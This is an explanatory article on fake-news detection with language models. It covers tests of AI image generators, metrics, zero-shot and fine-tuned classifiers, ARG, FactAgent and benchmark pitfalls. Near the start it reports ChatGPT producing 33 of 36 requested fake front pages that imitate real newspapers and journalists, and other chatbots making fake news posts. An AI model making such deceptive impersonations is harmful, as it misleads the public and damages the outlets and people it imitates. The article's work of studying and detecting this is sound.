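# Detecting fake news with language models: text-only methods and posts whose text and images are both machine-generated

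## What has to be decided about a post: is it true, and was it made by a machine?

Fake news detection means judging whether a news item, usually an article or a social media post, makes false claims. Researchers first tried to automate it with programs that learned from word patterns, later with neural networks, and since about 2023 also with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs learn from very large amounts of text and can write, classify and answer questions. Much of this research uses only text, but posts now often include images, and generative models can produce both the text and the images.

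NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) describes a test of how readily ChatGPT's image generator makes a complete fake. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, took 18 false claims that were already circulating and had been debunked, six each for Italy, Germany and France. It asked the generator for a newspaper front page on each claim, once in English and once in the country's own language. *ChatGPT ha creato 33 false prime pagine su 36 richieste* (Tremolada, 2026) reports that the generator produced 33 false front pages from 36 requests, or 92%. It fulfilled 12 of 12 requests for Italy, 11 for Germany and 10 for France. NewsGuard had not named any newspaper, yet all 33 pages imitated a real one, most often *La Repubblica*, and 16 carried the names of real journalists. On one *Repubblica* page, Italy's prime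 minister, Giorgia Meloni, announces the closure of US military bases in Europe, which she never did. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, replied that its rules forbid using its tools to deceive or impersonate, and that it acts on violations it finds.

The 92% measures how often the generator carried out those 36 requests. Tremolada points out that measuring how many people would believe or share the pages would take another test. Other tests have had similar results. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) puts the rate at 80% for false images about candidates in the US midterm elections. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* reports that when the German newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots for fake news posts in the style of real outlets, three complied, though Microsoft's Copilot added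 a visible AI label. Pictures like these reach the public. *FAKE AI-Generated Charlie Hebdo Cover On French Protests* (2026), from the fact-checking site Lead Stories, is about a viral cover that the French satirical weekly never printed.

### Two questions, four kinds of post

A post's veracity is whether its claims are true. A post is machine-generated if a generative model produced its content. Both human-made and machine-generated posts can be true or false.

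| | People made it | Generative models made it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | A reporter's account of a council vote, with a photographer's picture of the chamber | A chatbot's accurate summary of the same vote, with an AI illustration labeled as one |
| **False** | A made-up quotation from a councillor, typed by a rival over a real portrait | A false front page with a generated headline, story and photograph |

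A fully generated post is one whose text and image both came from generative models. It can belong in either row of the right-hand column.

People often mislead with real photographs. *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren et al., 2026) reproduces a post reporting that Pakistan claimed to have shot down an Indian Rafale fighter. The photograph in the post showed a MiG-29 that had crashed in Rajasthan in September 2024. Researchers call a real photograph paired with text about something else an out-of-context image. A tool that looks only for synthetic images should correctly classify this photograph as real, but the reader still wouldn't know whether Pakistan had shot down a Rafale.

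Whether an event happened and whether a picture of it is real are separate questions, so a synthetic picture does not prove that nothing happened. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put questions about circulating claims to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. Grok accepted an AI-generated image of burning ambulances as a real scene from the March arson attack in Golders Green, London. Grok, ChatGPT and two Gemini models also accepted an AI-generated image of Earth as a real one from the Artemis II space mission. Both the attack and the mission took place. A model with some record of an event may treat that record as support for the picture, though these errors alone cannot establish the cause.

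A post with a picture usually makes at least two claims, that something happened and that the picture shows it. An illustration labeled as AI-made doesn't make the second claim, which is why the table specifies a label. Without that label, a synthetic picture of a real fire misleads readers about what a camera recorded, even if the report is true. A single true-or-false label for the whole post can't show that one claim is true and the other false, so a test has to state which claim its label refers to.

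Some detection methods fold the two questions together. In a survey of the field, Ai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradigm Shift*, divide deception into authenticity (has someone synthesized or altered the media?), consistency (do text and image agree?) and intent (does the framing manipulate?). They then propose a combined score,

s = h + λ_F·F + λ_D·D + λ_I·I,

where h reflects how the claim fares against outside evidence, F measures signs of forgery, D measures disagreement between text and image, and I measures manipulative intent. The λs are weights. The post counts as fake if s, converted to a probability, exceeds a chosen threshold. With a positive λ_F, a synthetic image pushes every post toward "fake", including the accurate summary of the council vote. Strong outside evidence in h can outweigh the push, but a system with weak evidence would penalize honest posts for their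 illustrations.

### How common AI-generated images are among misleading posts

Borenstein and colleagues studied how pictures mislead in practice. They used data from Community Notes, a feature that lets X users attach corrections to posts they consider misleading and rate one another's corrections. Their dataset has 26,979 posts with images, covering seven languages and the period from January 2021 to January 2026. They built a taxonomy of 25 ways a picture can contribute to a false impression, and had Qwen3.5 27B, a model that accepts text and images, assign one to each post.

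The most common mechanism, found in more than 7,000 posts, was slanting, where the picture is genuine and correctly identified but the post exaggerates or misinterprets what the picture shows. Decorative pictures, which play no part in the deception, and mismatches of person, place, time or event were the next most common. AI-generated images were about as frequent as forged ones, such as fake documents and fake tweets. Both were more common than any kind of alteration to a real image except changes to its text. AI-generated images were especially common in posts about technology and science. They were rarer in an older collection from professional fact-checkers, which covers March 2022 to October 2023 and so mostly predates the recent surge in image generation.

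These ranks are approximate. When two of the researchers checked a sample of the model's labels, they accepted 79.3%. Two experts who independently labeled 100 posts chose the same broad mechanism only 65.2% of the time. The labels are therefore too noisy to tell whether AI-generated or forged images rank slightly higher.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) gives percentages, using the same Community Notes over the same years with a simpler set of categories. Of about 66,000 pairings of a note with an image post, 60.2% involved real pictures with misleading captions, 23.3% edited pictures and 16.3% AI-generated ones. A hand check of 100 image posts labeled AI-generated agreed with the label for 91 of them. The AI-generated group was growing, and its share of the 1% of posts with the most likes, reposts and replies each month was on average 1.56 times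 its share of all the posts.

Both samples consist of posts that somebody had already flagged as misleading, so they cannot be used to estimate how many accurate posts carry AI illustrations. Neither study labeled the text as human-written or machine-written, so they cannot be used to count fully generated posts either. Counting those requires a dataset that records veracity and machine generation separately, as Weibo26 does.

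### An invented post, and the models that could make or judge it

Consider a post about a town called Aldermouth:

> The Mill Street bridge in Aldermouth collapsed at 7:40 this morning. Police have closed both approaches, and divers are searching the river for two cars.

The photograph below the text shows a broken bridge span over brown water, with police tape in the foreground. A language model wrote the report, and an image generator made the photograph from it. The town, bridge and post are all invented, but if Aldermouth existed and its bridge were standing, the post would be a fully generated lie.

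Suppose instead that the bridge did fall at 7:40, and that someone in a hurry used the same two models to produce a post with identical text and an identical image. The report would be true, but the picture would still not be a photograph of the scene. Anyone judging the post from its contents alone would have the same evidence in both cases.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text "The Mill Street bridge in Aldermouth", it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training on existing text sets those probabilities, and further training gets the model to follow instructions. The procedure does not require an event to have happened, so the model could continue with "collapsed at 7:40 this morning" even if the bridge is still standing.

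The same model can classify a text. A user supplies the report, asks whether it is true or false, and treats the model's next words as the verdict. Researchers call this zero-shot use, because the model receives an instruction but no training examples for the task. The alternative is a fine-tuned classifier, often a small model such as BERT that researchers have trained further on news with true and false labels. Ai and colleagues set out the calculation. An encoder φ turns the text T into a list of numbers, and a classifier f turns that list into a single score. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

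P(fake | T) = σ(f(φ(T))).

Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −[y·log P + (1 − y)·log(1 − P)], with y = 1 for a fake item and y = 0 for a real one. A confident wrong answer produces a large loss. The classifier therefore learns whatever differences in wording separate the examples labeled fake from those labeled real, whether or not those differences relate to the facts. A text-only detector is any system that judges a post from its words alone, by either route.

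Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and gradually removes it over a series of steps. A numerical encoding of the prompt steers every step toward pictures that match the words. Some other generators build the image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text. Given the Aldermouth report as a prompt, either kind would tend to draw a river, a gap in the roadway and emergency vehicles, because pictures with similar captions usually contain them.

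A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images as input (papers call it an MLLM, a VLM or an LVLM). Typically, it divides the picture into small square patches, and an image encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another layer converts these lists into the form the model uses for words, so that it can process patches and words together and write an answer about both. The encoder has often been trained on pictures paired with captions. In each batch of pairs, training raises the similarity between each picture and its own caption relative to the other captions. This helps the encoder recognize that a picture shows a collapsed bridge, but does not directly train it to tell whether a camera took the picture.

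### Counting right and wrong answers

A detector's results can be summarized in four counts. The table below gives these counts for GPT-5-mini, a small multimodal model from OpenAI, classifying images zero-shot as AI-generated or real. The counts are calculated for 1,000 images of each kind from rates that Chrysidis and colleagues measured, rounded to whole percentages.

| | Flagged as AI-generated | Passed as real |
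|---|---|---|
| **1,000 AI-generated images** | 550 | 450 |
| **1,000 real images** | 150 | 850 |

- **True positive rate**, or recall: the share of fakes that the detector flags. Here it is 550/1,000, or 55%.
- **False positive rate**: the share of genuine items that the detector wrongly flags, 150/1,000, or 15%.
- **Precision**: the share of flagged items that really are fake, 550/(550 + 150), or about 79%.
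- **F1**: the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives about 0.65.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 1,400/2,000, or 70%. F1 can mislead, because a useless detector that flags every image would have 100% recall and 50% precision on this set, giving it an F1 of 0.67, slightly better than GPT-5-mini's. Macro-F1 reduces this problem by averaging the F1 scores for each class. The detector that flags everything has an F1 of zero on real images, so its macro-F1 is 0.33, against 0.69 for GPT-5-mini.

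Precision also depends on how common AI-generated images are. The table has equal numbers of each kind, whereas AI-generated images made up 16.3% of the flagged image posts on X. In 1,000 posts with that mix, the same detector would catch about 90 of the 163 AI-generated images and wrongly label about 126 of the other 837 as AI-generated. Precision would fall from 79% to about 42%, assuming that edited pictures trigger false alarms as often as the unedited ones in the test. On a platform where AI-generated images were rarer, an even larger share of the detector's positive results would be wrong.

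People also mistake real content for AI-generated content. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies a Reddit forum whose members guess whether pictures are real. The odds that the community would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month over the study period. Its accuracy on AI-generated items improved at a similar pace, which fits a general rise in suspicion better than an improved ability to tell the two apart.

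"Fake" in these definitions can mean false or machine-generated, depending on the test. The GPT-5-mini figures concern only how the images were made. The real images in that test all came from posts with misleading captions, so a detector of false posts should have flagged them all.

### Four checks on the bridge post

A checker can start with the text, which takes the least effort to examine. The Aldermouth report is short and specific, reads like news agency copy, and doesn't contradict common knowledge. A text-only detector can compare its wording with that of earlier true and false news. A language model can also be used to judge whether the events are plausible, and they are, since bridges do sometimes collapse.

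The next factor is image-text consistency, or how well the picture shows what the text says. Ai and colleagues define disagreement as D = 1 − sim(text, image), where sim measures how close the two encodings are. D should be high for a picture of calm weather next to a hurricane warning and low for the bridge photograph, which was generated from the report itself.

The third check concerns the image alone. A synthetic-image detector, a model trained only for this purpose, looks for traces left by the generator. A checker can also look for a provenance mark, which is a watermark or signed record of a file's origin, added when someone makes or edits the file. A positive finding would show that the picture is not a photograph of the scene, but the bridge may still have fallen.

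Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Ursula von der Leyen With Jeffrey Epstein* (2026) reports two kinds of check, one of the image file and one against outside records. OpenAI's verification tool found a watermark in the picture of the European Commission president with Epstein, which indicated that OpenAI's tools had generated it. The case and document numbers on the image also matched nothing in the files that the US Department of Justice had published. For Aldermouth, the outside sources would be the police, the road authority, the local newspaper and any camera that overlooks the river. A traffic camera that shows cars crossing at nine o'clock would refute the report. A search that finds nothing at eight o'clock is much weaker evidence, because a real collapse twenty minutes earlier might not have reached the news yet.

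## Judging a news text with a language model

The quickest way to check the Aldermouth report is to paste it into a chatbot and ask whether it is true. Someone who finds the answers unreliable can ask the model to reason first, train a small classifier instead, combine the model with a classifier, or give the model a checklist and a search engine. Most early tests used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, so their scores are mainly useful for comparing the methods.

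### A direct question

In *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a description of the task and a news item, and asked whether the item was real or fake. They tested it on two labeled datasets: Weibo21, from the Chinese social network Weibo, and GossipCop, which covers celebrity news in English. With no examples in the prompt (zero-shot), the macro-F1 was 0.68 on Weibo21 and 0.57 on GossipCop. Adding four labeled examples, two real and two fake, raised the scores to 0.73 and 0.70.

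Accuracy makes these results look better than they are. With its best prompt, GPT-3.5 classified 81.3% of the GossipCop test items correctly. But 1,024 of the 1,258 items were real, so a program that always answered "real" would have scored 81.4%.

### Writing out the reasoning first

Researchers often add the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt so that the model writes an analysis before its verdict. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, can help because the model can base its verdict on the analysis.

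In practice, step-by-step prompting had inconsistent effects. It raised GPT-3.5's zero-shot score on GossipCop from 0.57 to 0.67 but made no difference on Weibo21, and when the prompt contained labeled examples, it lowered the Weibo21 score from 0.73 to 0.68. *Large Language Model Agent for Fake News Detection* (Li, Zhang and Malthouse, 2024) also tested GPT-3.5 and reports that accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on 100 items from the US fact-checking site PolitiFact.

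Li and colleagues found that the model's errors often came from omitting a necessary reasoning step. The instruction to think step by step doesn't specify which steps, so the model may discuss the tone of a headline at length without addressing whether the event is plausible. GPT-3.5 did better with a narrower instruction, reaching 80% on the same PolitiFact items when asked only whether the news fitted common sense.

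Hu and colleagues found a second problem, in how the model combined its own observations. They sorted 1,000 of GPT-3.5's analyses by hand and found that most discussed the writing style, common sense or both. When they told the model to consider only common sense, it scored 0.70 on GossipCop, against 0.67 when it could consider anything. On Weibo21 the two scores were level. If the model had weighed the evidence well, considering more of it should not have lowered its score on GossipCop.

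Scores were lowest, about 0.63 in both languages, when GPT-3.5's analysis relied on its memory of facts. Hu and colleagues suspect hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as facts. The news items analyzed this way may also have been harder to judge.

### A small classifier trained on labeled news

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on 5,204 Chinese and 3,884 English items and tested it on later ones. BERT is far smaller than GPT-3.5 and was given at most the first 170 tokens of each item, yet it scored 0.75 and 0.77, higher than GPT-3.5 with any of the four prompts. The advantage came from the training examples, which let BERT learn how the fake items in these collections differed from the real ones instead of relying on general knowledge of fake news, as GPT-3.5 had to.

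Raza, Paulen-Patterson and Ding (2024), in *Fake News Detection*, repeated the comparison with small language models that they could also fine-tune. They collected 10,000 news articles from May to October 2023, had GPT-4 label each one real or fake, and had eight people review the labels. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, reached an F1 of 0.90 and BERT 0.85. Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, scored 0.55 zero-shot, 0.66 with five examples in the prompt and 0.80 after fine-tuning. Llama 2 7B scored 0.48, 0.56 and 0.77 under the same conditions. One sentence in the paper's discussion reverses the result, but the scores show that the BERT-like models did better. The language models were more robust than the BERT-like models when the researchers altered the wording of the test articles.

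Fine-tuning therefore accounted for most of the difference between a poor detector and a good one, though BERT-like models still led by a smaller margin after it. However, GPT-4 assigned the labels from each article's title and text, so a classifier could do well by learning what GPT-4 and its reviewers found suspicious, even where they were wrong about the facts.

*Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (Fontana, Corso and colleagues, 2025) used verdicts from professional fact-checkers instead. Its models included Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, both larger than those Raza and colleagues tested. Given a claim and a fact-checking article, Llama 3 70B was much better than a fine-tuned RoBERTa at recognizing whether the article was about the claim, with an F1 of about 0.9. RoBERTa consistently did better when the models had only the claim, its date and usually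 its author. All the language models had more trouble confirming true claims than rejecting false ones. The researchers tried 24 prompts on the tasks that supplied an article, and no style of prompt was best for every model.

### The language model as adviser

GPT-3.5's verdicts were worse than BERT's, but its analyses could still be useful. One false post in the data offered detailed photographs of surgery on the Chinese hurdler Liu Xiang. GPT-3.5 labeled the post real when asked directly. When asked about common sense, it wrote that pictures of real surgery generally don't become public, and when asked about the wording, it wrote that the emotional language was meant to attract readers. A small model given both analyses as extra input classified the post correctly.

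To estimate how much such notes could add, Hu and colleagues compared the verdicts of BERT, GPT-3.5 looking only at the wording, and GPT-3.5 looking only at common sense. Choosing a correct verdict whenever at least one of the three was correct would give a macro-F1 of 0.91 on Weibo21 and 0.88 on GossipCop. A majority vote scored only 0.74 and 0.72, below BERT alone, so a detector needed some way to tell which verdict to trust on each item.

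Their solution is a network called ARG, for adaptive rationale guidance. A rationale here is one of GPT-3.5's written analyses. ARG works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 writes one rationale about the article's wording and one about common sense.
2. One copy of BERT encodes the article, and another encodes the rationales.
3. A mechanism called cross-attention matches the tokens of each rationale with the relevant tokens of the article, and the other way round. This produces a version of the article's encoding that reflects the rationale, and a version of the rationale's encoding that reflects the article.
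4. A small network predicts from each rationale which verdict GPT-3.5 reached. Training on this task helps ARG recognize which way a rationale points.
5. Another small network estimates whether each rationale is useful. In training, a rationale counts as useful if GPT-3.5's verdict was correct.
6. From the same encoding that step 5 uses, ARG computes a weight for each rationale and multiplies the rationale's contribution by it.

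A final classifier then receives the weighted sum

f = w_x·x + w_t·f_t + w_c·f_c,

where x encodes the article alone, and f_t and f_c are the article's encodings in the light of the wording and common-sense rationales, already multiplied by the weights from step 6. The three w's are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network learns once for the whole task, whereas the weights from step 6 change from article to article. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss on the real-or-fake labels plus smaller terms for errors in steps 4 and 5.

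The macro-F1 scores show what each arrangement added:

| Method | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, best prompt | 0.725 | 0.702 |
| BERT | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge, with BERT's verdict and confidence in the prompt | 0.757 | 0.736 |
| BERT with the rationales simply added | 0.767 | 0.777 |
| ARG | 0.784 | 0.790 |
| ARG-D, which needs no rationales in use | 0.771 | 0.778 |

The third and fourth rows, which both combine GPT-3.5 with BERT, are the best evidence for using the language model as an adviser. When GPT-3.5 made the final decision, the pair did barely better than BERT alone on Weibo21 and worse on GossipCop. When BERT made the final decision, the pair beat BERT alone on both. Only BERT had been trained on thousands of labeled cases, so it was better able to detect when an argument like "the language is emotional" is relevant.

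The weighting contributed less, since ARG still scored 0.781 and 0.782 without the usefulness estimate in step 5. The whole network scored about three points higher than BERT, but still well below the 0.91 and 0.88 that perfect selection would have achieved.

ARG queries GPT-3.5 for every article, which costs money. ARG-D avoids this cost because it is trained to reproduce ARG's combined encoding f from the article alone. In a simulation, Hu and colleagues used ARG-D for most items and sent the 23% with its least confident predictions to ARG. The combination scored 0.784, the same as using ARG for every item.

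Later work has kept this division of labor but changed the kind of advice the large model gives. In *Is LLMs Hallucination Usable?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 write two analyses of each training item, one sound and one deliberately wrong. They then trained a pair of BERT encoders to place the article close to the sound analysis and far from the wrong one. The prompts for the analyses contained the correct label, so using the analyses at test time would have revealed the answer. To avoid this, the team trained a second model to reproduce the result from the news text alone.

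### An agent with tools and a checklist

FactAgent, developed by Li and colleagues, lets a language model decide whether a news text is fake but fixes the steps it follows. It is an agent, a program in which a language model works through a task in stages and can use outside tools. It needs no training on labeled news.

GPT-3.5 first decides whether the item is about politics, then runs up to six checks, which the paper calls tools. Three use only the model's own knowledge to look for sensational phrasing, for errors such as misspellings or words in capitals, and for conflicts with common sense. A fourth looks for partisan slant and applies only to political news. The fifth searches the web for conflicting reports, excluding any published after the item. The sixth assesses the web domain that published the item, using the model's knowledge of the site and a database of domains that have carried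 verified real or fake news. Finally, GPT-3.5 compares the findings with a written checklist and answers "real" or "fake".

The researchers tested FactAgent on 100 items each from PolitiFact, GossipCop and Snopes, a site that checks rumors of all kinds. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system, of some of its tools alone and of the simpler methods:

| Method | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Snopes |
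|---|---|---|---|
| Plain zero-shot prompt | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Phrasing tool alone | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Common-sense tool alone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Domain tool alone | 0.81 | 0.63 | not available |
| Search tool alone | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| FactAgent | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

FactAgent beat the plain prompt by 13 to 22 points with the same underlying model, so splitting the task into specific questions clearly helped. Its lead over BERT is less certain. On PolitiFact, the lead is three articles out of 100, and sampling error alone could move a score of 0.88 by about six points either way. The comparison was also uneven on PolitiFact and GossipCop, where FactAgent had the publisher's domain and the date, while BERT had only the headline.

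On Snopes, where both systems started from only the headline, FactAgent led by 12 points. Most of that lead probably came from the search engine, since the search tool alone scored 0.73. BERT was also weaker on Snopes than on the other two collections, which suggests that the wording of those headlines was less useful for judging whether they were true.

Li and colleagues also let GPT-3.5 choose which tools to use. It favored tools that examine the text over the domain check. Accuracy dropped on GossipCop, stayed about the same on PolitiFact and rose slightly on Snopes. Replacing the final comparison with a majority vote of the tools lowered the scores on all three collections. Hu and colleagues had earlier found the same problem with voting.

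### What newer models changed

Newer models still give unreliable verdicts when they are not supplied with evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on about 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's six-step scale, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 reached a macro-F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3, where random guessing would score at most about 0.17. These scores are not comparable with those from the FactAgent test, because choosing among six ratings is harder than choosing between real and fake, and confusing "Mostly true" with "Half true" is a smaller mistake than taking a hoax for news.

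The test included models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Better reasoning is of limited use when a model lacks the relevant facts, and these models improved on the standard ones by an average of 0.06. One of Google's reasoning models did slightly worse than its standard counterpart.

Supplying the facts made a much larger difference. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, though Google's Gemini models gained nothing from it and rarely cited a source. When DeVerna and colleagues gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90. Those summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, and for 98% of the claims, the six summaries the system retrieved included the matching one. The 0.90 therefore measures how well a model can find and copy a professional's answer. That would help with an old rumor that has resurfaced, but not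 with a report that a bridge fell twenty minutes ago, which no one has fact-checked yet.

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a test for that situation. It uses 737 news events from November 2025, later than the training data of the models tested. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims about these events, and human reviewers checked them. About a third of the claims were real, a third fake and a third ambiguous. The models received background information and search results from three periods, ending three days before the event, on the day of the headline, or three days after it.

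The table gives two of the scores for some of the 18 models. The first is accuracy on the final verdict with the most evidence. The second is macro-F1 with the least evidence, where "ambiguous" counts as correct whenever the reviewers thought the evidence was not enough to decide.

| Model | Accuracy, evidence up to three days after | Macro-F1, evidence up to three days before |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 82.1% | 0.54 |
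| GPT-5.1 | 81.0% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 0.34 |

GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o by seven points when both had the later evidence, but the timing of the evidence mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5.1's accuracy was 52% when it had to give a final verdict from evidence that ended three days before the event.

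The second column shows whether a model can withhold a verdict when it lacks evidence. For 84% of the claims, the right answer at that stage was "ambiguous", and always giving that answer would yield a macro-F1 of 0.30. Llama 3.3 70B scored only slightly higher because it kept answering "real" or "fake" without enough evidence. GPT-5.2 was the best of the 18 models at separating claims it could already settle from those it couldn't. GPT-5.1 did better on final verdicts, so the two abilities don't necessarily improve together.

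Fine-tuning still has an advantage on at least one closely related task, recognizing propaganda. *ProBel* (2026) tests models on this task in English and Arabic. In English, the fine-tuned model had a macro-F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.66 for GPT-5. In Arabic, it scored 0.76, compared with 0.65 for GPT-5 and 0.51 for Gemini. Propaganda can be true, so the task is closer to judging style than judging facts, and labeled examples should help most with style.

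The clearest improvement is in detecting false articles written by language models. In *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), GPT-5.1 flagged 49% to 87% of them, depending on how they were produced, while GPT-4o flagged 2% to 29%. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in these tests.

### Events after the training cutoff

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, and without a search tool the model has no information about later events. It can still judge whether a report of such an event is plausible, but plausible events often don't happen.

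This limit is hard to measure. Fontana and colleagues compared claims from 2024, which might postdate the models' training, with older ones. The models had much lower F1 scores on true claims from 2024. They may have lacked the facts, but the different mix of true and false claims could also cause a large drop by itself. Only 30 of the 500 claims from 2024 were true, while the earlier years had equal numbers of true and false claims. A detector that accepts 70% of true claims and 20% of false ones would have an F1 on true claims of 0.74 with equal numbers and 0.29 with the 2024 mix.

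Recent claims can also be easier to judge than they seem. *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) reports that detectors stayed accurate on post-cutoff claims from fact-checking sites, and suggests that shallow patterns in such claims are part of the reason. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) gives another explanation. Six models wrote fact-checking articles about recent claims, and some closely matched the articles that professionals had published after the cutoff. Those claims concerned older events or established policies, or the models could settle them by combining several older facts. For example, the old voting record may be enough to check a new claim that a politician once voted for a certain law. But no fact from before 7:40 that morning could confirm or refute the Aldermouth report.

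### Style and source as substitutes for truth

In some collections, the most obvious difference between the fake and real articles is the publisher. All the real news in ISOT, a widely used set of about 45,000 articles, came from the Reuters news agency. *FakeSwarm* (2023) points out that texts beginning with "Reuters" were always real, and removes the source line before training. Many detectors have scored above 99% on a redistributed version of the same articles. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines whether these scores reflect shortcut learning, in which a model relies on surface features that happen to go with the label.

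Zero-shot models can use the same shortcut. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Detecting Fake News* (Koka, Vuong and Kataria, 2024) tested six models on 15 real and 15 fake articles from a public collection. Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral Large classified all 30 correctly, and the weakest model got 27 right. The paper's example of a real article opens with "WASHINGTON (Reuters)", and its example of a fake one has a headline about Donald Trump's "embarrassing" New Year's Eve message. A reader could tell which of the two was real without knowing anything about the events.

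Source labels raise a similar problem. Raza and colleagues also used NELA-GT, which labels each article with its publisher's reliability rating. A detector trained on those labels learns to recognize unreliable publishers, so it will tend to miss false stories in respected newspapers and reject true ones on disreputable sites. FactAgent's domain check carries the same risk, although a publisher's record is reasonable evidence when a person weighs it alongside other evidence.

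Writers of false news can also copy the style of real reporting. He, Zhang and colleagues argue in *FACTGUARD* that this is making style-based detection less effective. One response is to train a detector on altered versions of articles so that it relies more on content than on the publisher's style. SheepDog, one of the detectors in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026), is trained this way. Such training makes style less likely to mislead the detector, but does not give it a record of what happened.

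### Benchmarks a model may have memorized

Many test collections have been online for years, along with the fact-checks that supplied their labels. A language model may have been trained on both, so a verdict that seems to come from analyzing the text could instead be memorized.

Xu and colleagues check for this by replacing the names in a claim and its evidence with invented ones, for example "Trump" with "Wannetta". A model that relies on the evidence should give the same verdict as before. They measure the drop in performance, Δ, and the overturn rate, OTR, which is the share of verdicts that change. Multiplying the two gives their indicator:

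SSA factor = Δ × OTR × 100.

If accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.74 and 10% of the verdicts changed, the factor would be 0.06 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.6. A high value suggests that the model relied on memorized information about the people involved.

Memorization makes high scores on old benchmarks hard to interpret, but it can't explain low ones, and a model exposed to a benchmark can still score poorly on it. *DCR* (2025) examines LIAR2, a six-label collection of political statements from 2007 to 2023. The language model Qwen2.5-7B had a contamination score of 57%, which suggests that its training data included related material, but its accuracy was low. Even when the researchers deliberately trained models on the test data, the best reached only about 45% to 50% accuracy. DeVerna and colleagues likewise measured low scores on claims whose PolitiFact verdicts were already on the web.

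### Confident explanations of wrong verdicts

Unlike BERT, language models such as GPT-3.5 can explain their verdicts, and a good explanation lets readers check the reasoning. But a wrong verdict can come with an equally fluent explanation. One false story in the Chinese data said that a Communist Party congress had approved marriage from the age of 18. GPT-3.5 called the story real and wrongly explained that Chinese law already allowed it, which would give readers who didn't know the law a specific, relevant reason to believe the story.

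FactAgent's explanations are more orderly because they follow the checklist point by point, but its final prompt rules out the answer "undetermined". In Li and colleagues' example, a story about the cast of the sitcom *That '70s Show*, the search found no contradicting article, and GPT-3.5 listed this as a sign that the story was not fake. At eight o'clock the Aldermouth report would pass this check and the ones on wording and common sense, so FactAgent would probably label it real whether or not the bridge had fallen.

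## When the false text was written by a machine

Text-only detectors rely partly on signs of careless or excited writing. FactAgent, for example, looks for misspellings, words in capitals and sensational phrasing. Language models rarely misspell words, and they write in whatever tone the user asks for, so a false story can read like a news agency report with no extra effort from the user.

In *MegaFake*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2024) compared fake news written by people with fake news written by machines. Sentences averaged 15.4 words in the human text and 23.1 in the machine text. The human text required about an eighth-grade US reading level, and the machine text an eleventh-grade level. Emotional words made up 5.4% of the human text and 2.1% of the machine text.

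Machine-written fakes look more credible than human-written ones on these measures. But the difference is so regular that a detector trained on enough machine-written fakes can learn it. The detector may then also flag true articles written by machines.

### Detectors that took machine writing as a sign of falsehood

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on machine-written fake news in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. They started from the PolitiFact and GossipCop collections of human-written news. For many of the fake articles, they gave ChatGPT the headline and a short description and had it write a new fake article. The resulting GossipCop++ dataset has 4,084 machine-written fakes, 4,084 human-written fakes and 4,169 human-written real articles. PolitiFact++ has 97, 97 and 194, respectively.

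The team trained ten detectors, two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and three similar models, on all three kinds of text. It then added a fourth kind to the test, real articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The table shows the share of GossipCop++ articles that four of the detectors classified correctly.

| Detector | Real, by people | Fake, by people | Fake, by ChatGPT | Real, paraphrased by ChatGPT |
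|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 80.9% | 78.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% |
| BERT-Base | 87.5% | 66.6% | 99.3% | 46.0% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 92.6% | 67.6% | 99.9% | 38.4% |
| ALBERT-Large | 93.0% | 56.4% | 98.5% | 58.0% |

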